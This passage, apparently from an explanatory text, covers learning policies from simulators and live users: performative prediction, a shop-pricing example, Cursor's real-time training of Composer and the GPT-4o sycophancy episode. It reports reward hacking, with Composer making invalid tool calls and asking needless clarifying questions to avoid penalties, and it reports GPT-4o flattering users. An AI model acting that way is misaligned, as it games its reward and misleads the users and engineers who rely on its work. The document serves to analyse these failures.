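In their later work on simulators, Ross and Bagnell replaced the human's corrections with observations of how the real system responded. In each round, they collected half of the new data by running the current policy and half by running a separate exploration policy, such as an expert's. They then refitted the simulator to all the data collected so far and optimized a new policy. Without the even split, data from the current policy could far outnumber the rest, and the simulator might never become accurate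 for better policies.

With repeated data collection, the guarantee no longer depends on how far the final policy strays from the original data. If the method doesn't find a good policy, then no simulator of the chosen type can fit all the data, and the designer needs a better type. In the helicopter tests, repeated collection beat a single batch with all three ways of exploring, and in hovering it eventually beat the expert controller. An older method that used the expert's data only in the first round stopped improving early.

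The same cycle suits chatbots because users' replies to the new assistant are the data needed to train the clone. The drawback is that real people use every unfinished version. Koster and colleagues used a similar cycle to develop their redistribution rule, which later won most of the votes.

Ross and Bagnell kept all their old data because a helicopter obeys the same physics in every round. People may change between rounds, which makes old records misleading. Fan and Ramadge suggest keeping only the last few rounds so that the data stays close to the current policy. When people adapt, this also discards their responses to rules that no longer apply, but it leaves less data to learn from.

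### When retraining settles on a bad policy

If people respond to each new model, refitting it changes the behaviour that the next model has to predict. Perdomo et al. (2020), who introduced performative prediction, worked out when repeated refitting converges. In each round, the designer fits the model with the smallest average loss on data from people responding to the previous model. The process is stable when refitting returns the same model.

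They proved that retraining settles on a unique stable model if

s × L / m < 1

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most s × L / m, where s is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, L is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data move, and m is how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. A value of 0.5 at least halves the distance, and any value below 1 guarantees that retraining converges. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), this condition is easier to meet when the model influences only part of the data. If it influences half, s can be twice as large before the guarantee fails.

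Retraining may never settle if people react too strongly. In one example from the 2020 paper, an event happens only when the model gives it a probability below one half, so the model's prediction alternates forever between 0 and 1 as it is retrained. An app that forecasts traffic jams could behave like this if every driver avoided the roads it marked as busy.

The shop shows what can happen even when retraining does settle. Its earlier figures fit the equation

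units sold = 200 − 40 × (today's price) + 30 × (price customers expect in future)

This gives 100 sales at a steady price of 10, 180 in a week when the price drops unexpectedly to 8, and 120 when the price stays at 8 permanently. Suppose that in every round the owner refits the clone using small surprise changes around the current price, then picks the price that the clone predicts will earn the most. With a unit cost of 5, that price is 5 + 0.375 × (expected price). Customers then learn to expect the new price, and the owner repeats the process.

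| Round | Price | Profit the clone predicts | Profit once customers expect the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.00 | – | 500 |
| 1 | 8.75 | 563 | 422 |
| 2 | 8.28 | 431 | 385 |
| 3 | 8.11 | 386 | 369 |
| Settled | 8.00 | 360 | 360 |

The process meets the condition, since s × L / m is 30 × 1 / 80, or 0.375. The clone's prediction improves until it is exactly right, but by then the owner earns 140 a week less than at the start. The best permanent price is 12.50, at which the shop would sell 75 units and earn 562.50. Retraining never reaches this price because the clone treats customers' expectations as fixed in every round, so it always overestimates the profit from a price cut.

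*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proved that a stable model can be the worst one available, even when retraining is certain to reach it. It recommends estimating how people's behaviour depends on the deployed model, then accounting for that dependence when optimizing. To do this, the shop's owner would need sales figures from several lasting prices, which again requires the expensive experiment of setting different permanent prices in different towns.

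There is little evidence from real people. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records but assumed how loan applicants would react. In the poaching game, refitting the model after every round with real players did not make up for leaving out how poachers learn from success and failure.

### Training on live users

Some companies now train on the behavior of real users instead of simulated ones. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the AI coding company Cursor does this for its model Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) from people using the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours.

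Jackson and colleagues added training on live users because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. Composer still learns mainly in simulated coding environments, where files and commands behave realistically. In controlled comparisons on users, its edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in people's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest but come from real work. No comparison with a version trained on simulated users is available.

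Cursor first used live training for Tab, which suggests code as a person types. Cursor reported that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. People therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the improvement came from leaving out unwanted ones.

Training on real users avoids the errors of a simulated user, but a policy can still exploit the reward. The designers of Composer, a coding model, originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a bad reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The designers corrected the reward in both cases.

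Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live training, because users who want to finish their work will object. That is plausible, but the engineers noticed the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, and they might have missed them if they had monitored only the reward.

Updating a policy frequently doesn't guarantee that training accounts for how people change their behaviour in response to it. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If people gradually stopped checking its code, that would affect later rewards but not the reward for today's edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent and to cover more complete results as agents take on longer tasks.

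### When real approval is the wrong target

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, showed how misleading quick feedback can be. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and soon withdrew it because it flattered users too much. In May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

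Tests on real users did not stop OpenAI from releasing a sycophantic version of GPT‑4o. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead because comparisons on users gave favourable results. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

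Simulator error can't explain this failure, because the ratings came from real people. As with the false booking confirmation, the problem was that what people approved of in the moment differed from what served them. A company can partly correct for this by asking the same users again weeks later, or by measuring whether they got what they came for, but those measurements arrive too late for a five-hour training cycle.

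### Matching the method to the shortfall

Designers can combine these methods, as Taobao's designers did by using both randomized records and a penalty on large actions. But using several simulators, a closeness penalty and short runs together adds overlapping protection, because all three mostly address the same part of the shortfall.

| Method | Simulator error | Behavioural response | Main cost |
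|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation in the old policy | Removes confounding and fills gaps in the records | Little effect, unless lasting policies vary at random too | Some people get a worse action |
| Several simulators, or a penalty on disagreement | Reduces errors that differ between simulators, but not shared ones | Little effect | More computing, and missed opportunities |
| Closeness penalty | Reduces errors about unfamiliar actions | Little effect on slow changes in expectations | Smaller improvements |
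| Short runs from real situations | Limits how far errors build up | Almost no effect | Weaker long-term planning |
| Deploying, refitting and repeating | Reduces errors in situations the new policy creates | Captures past changes, but may settle on a poor policy | Time, and users who get unfinished versions |
| Training on live users | Removes the simulated user, but the reward can still be wrong | Captures it only if the reward includes later outcomes | Mistakes affect real users |
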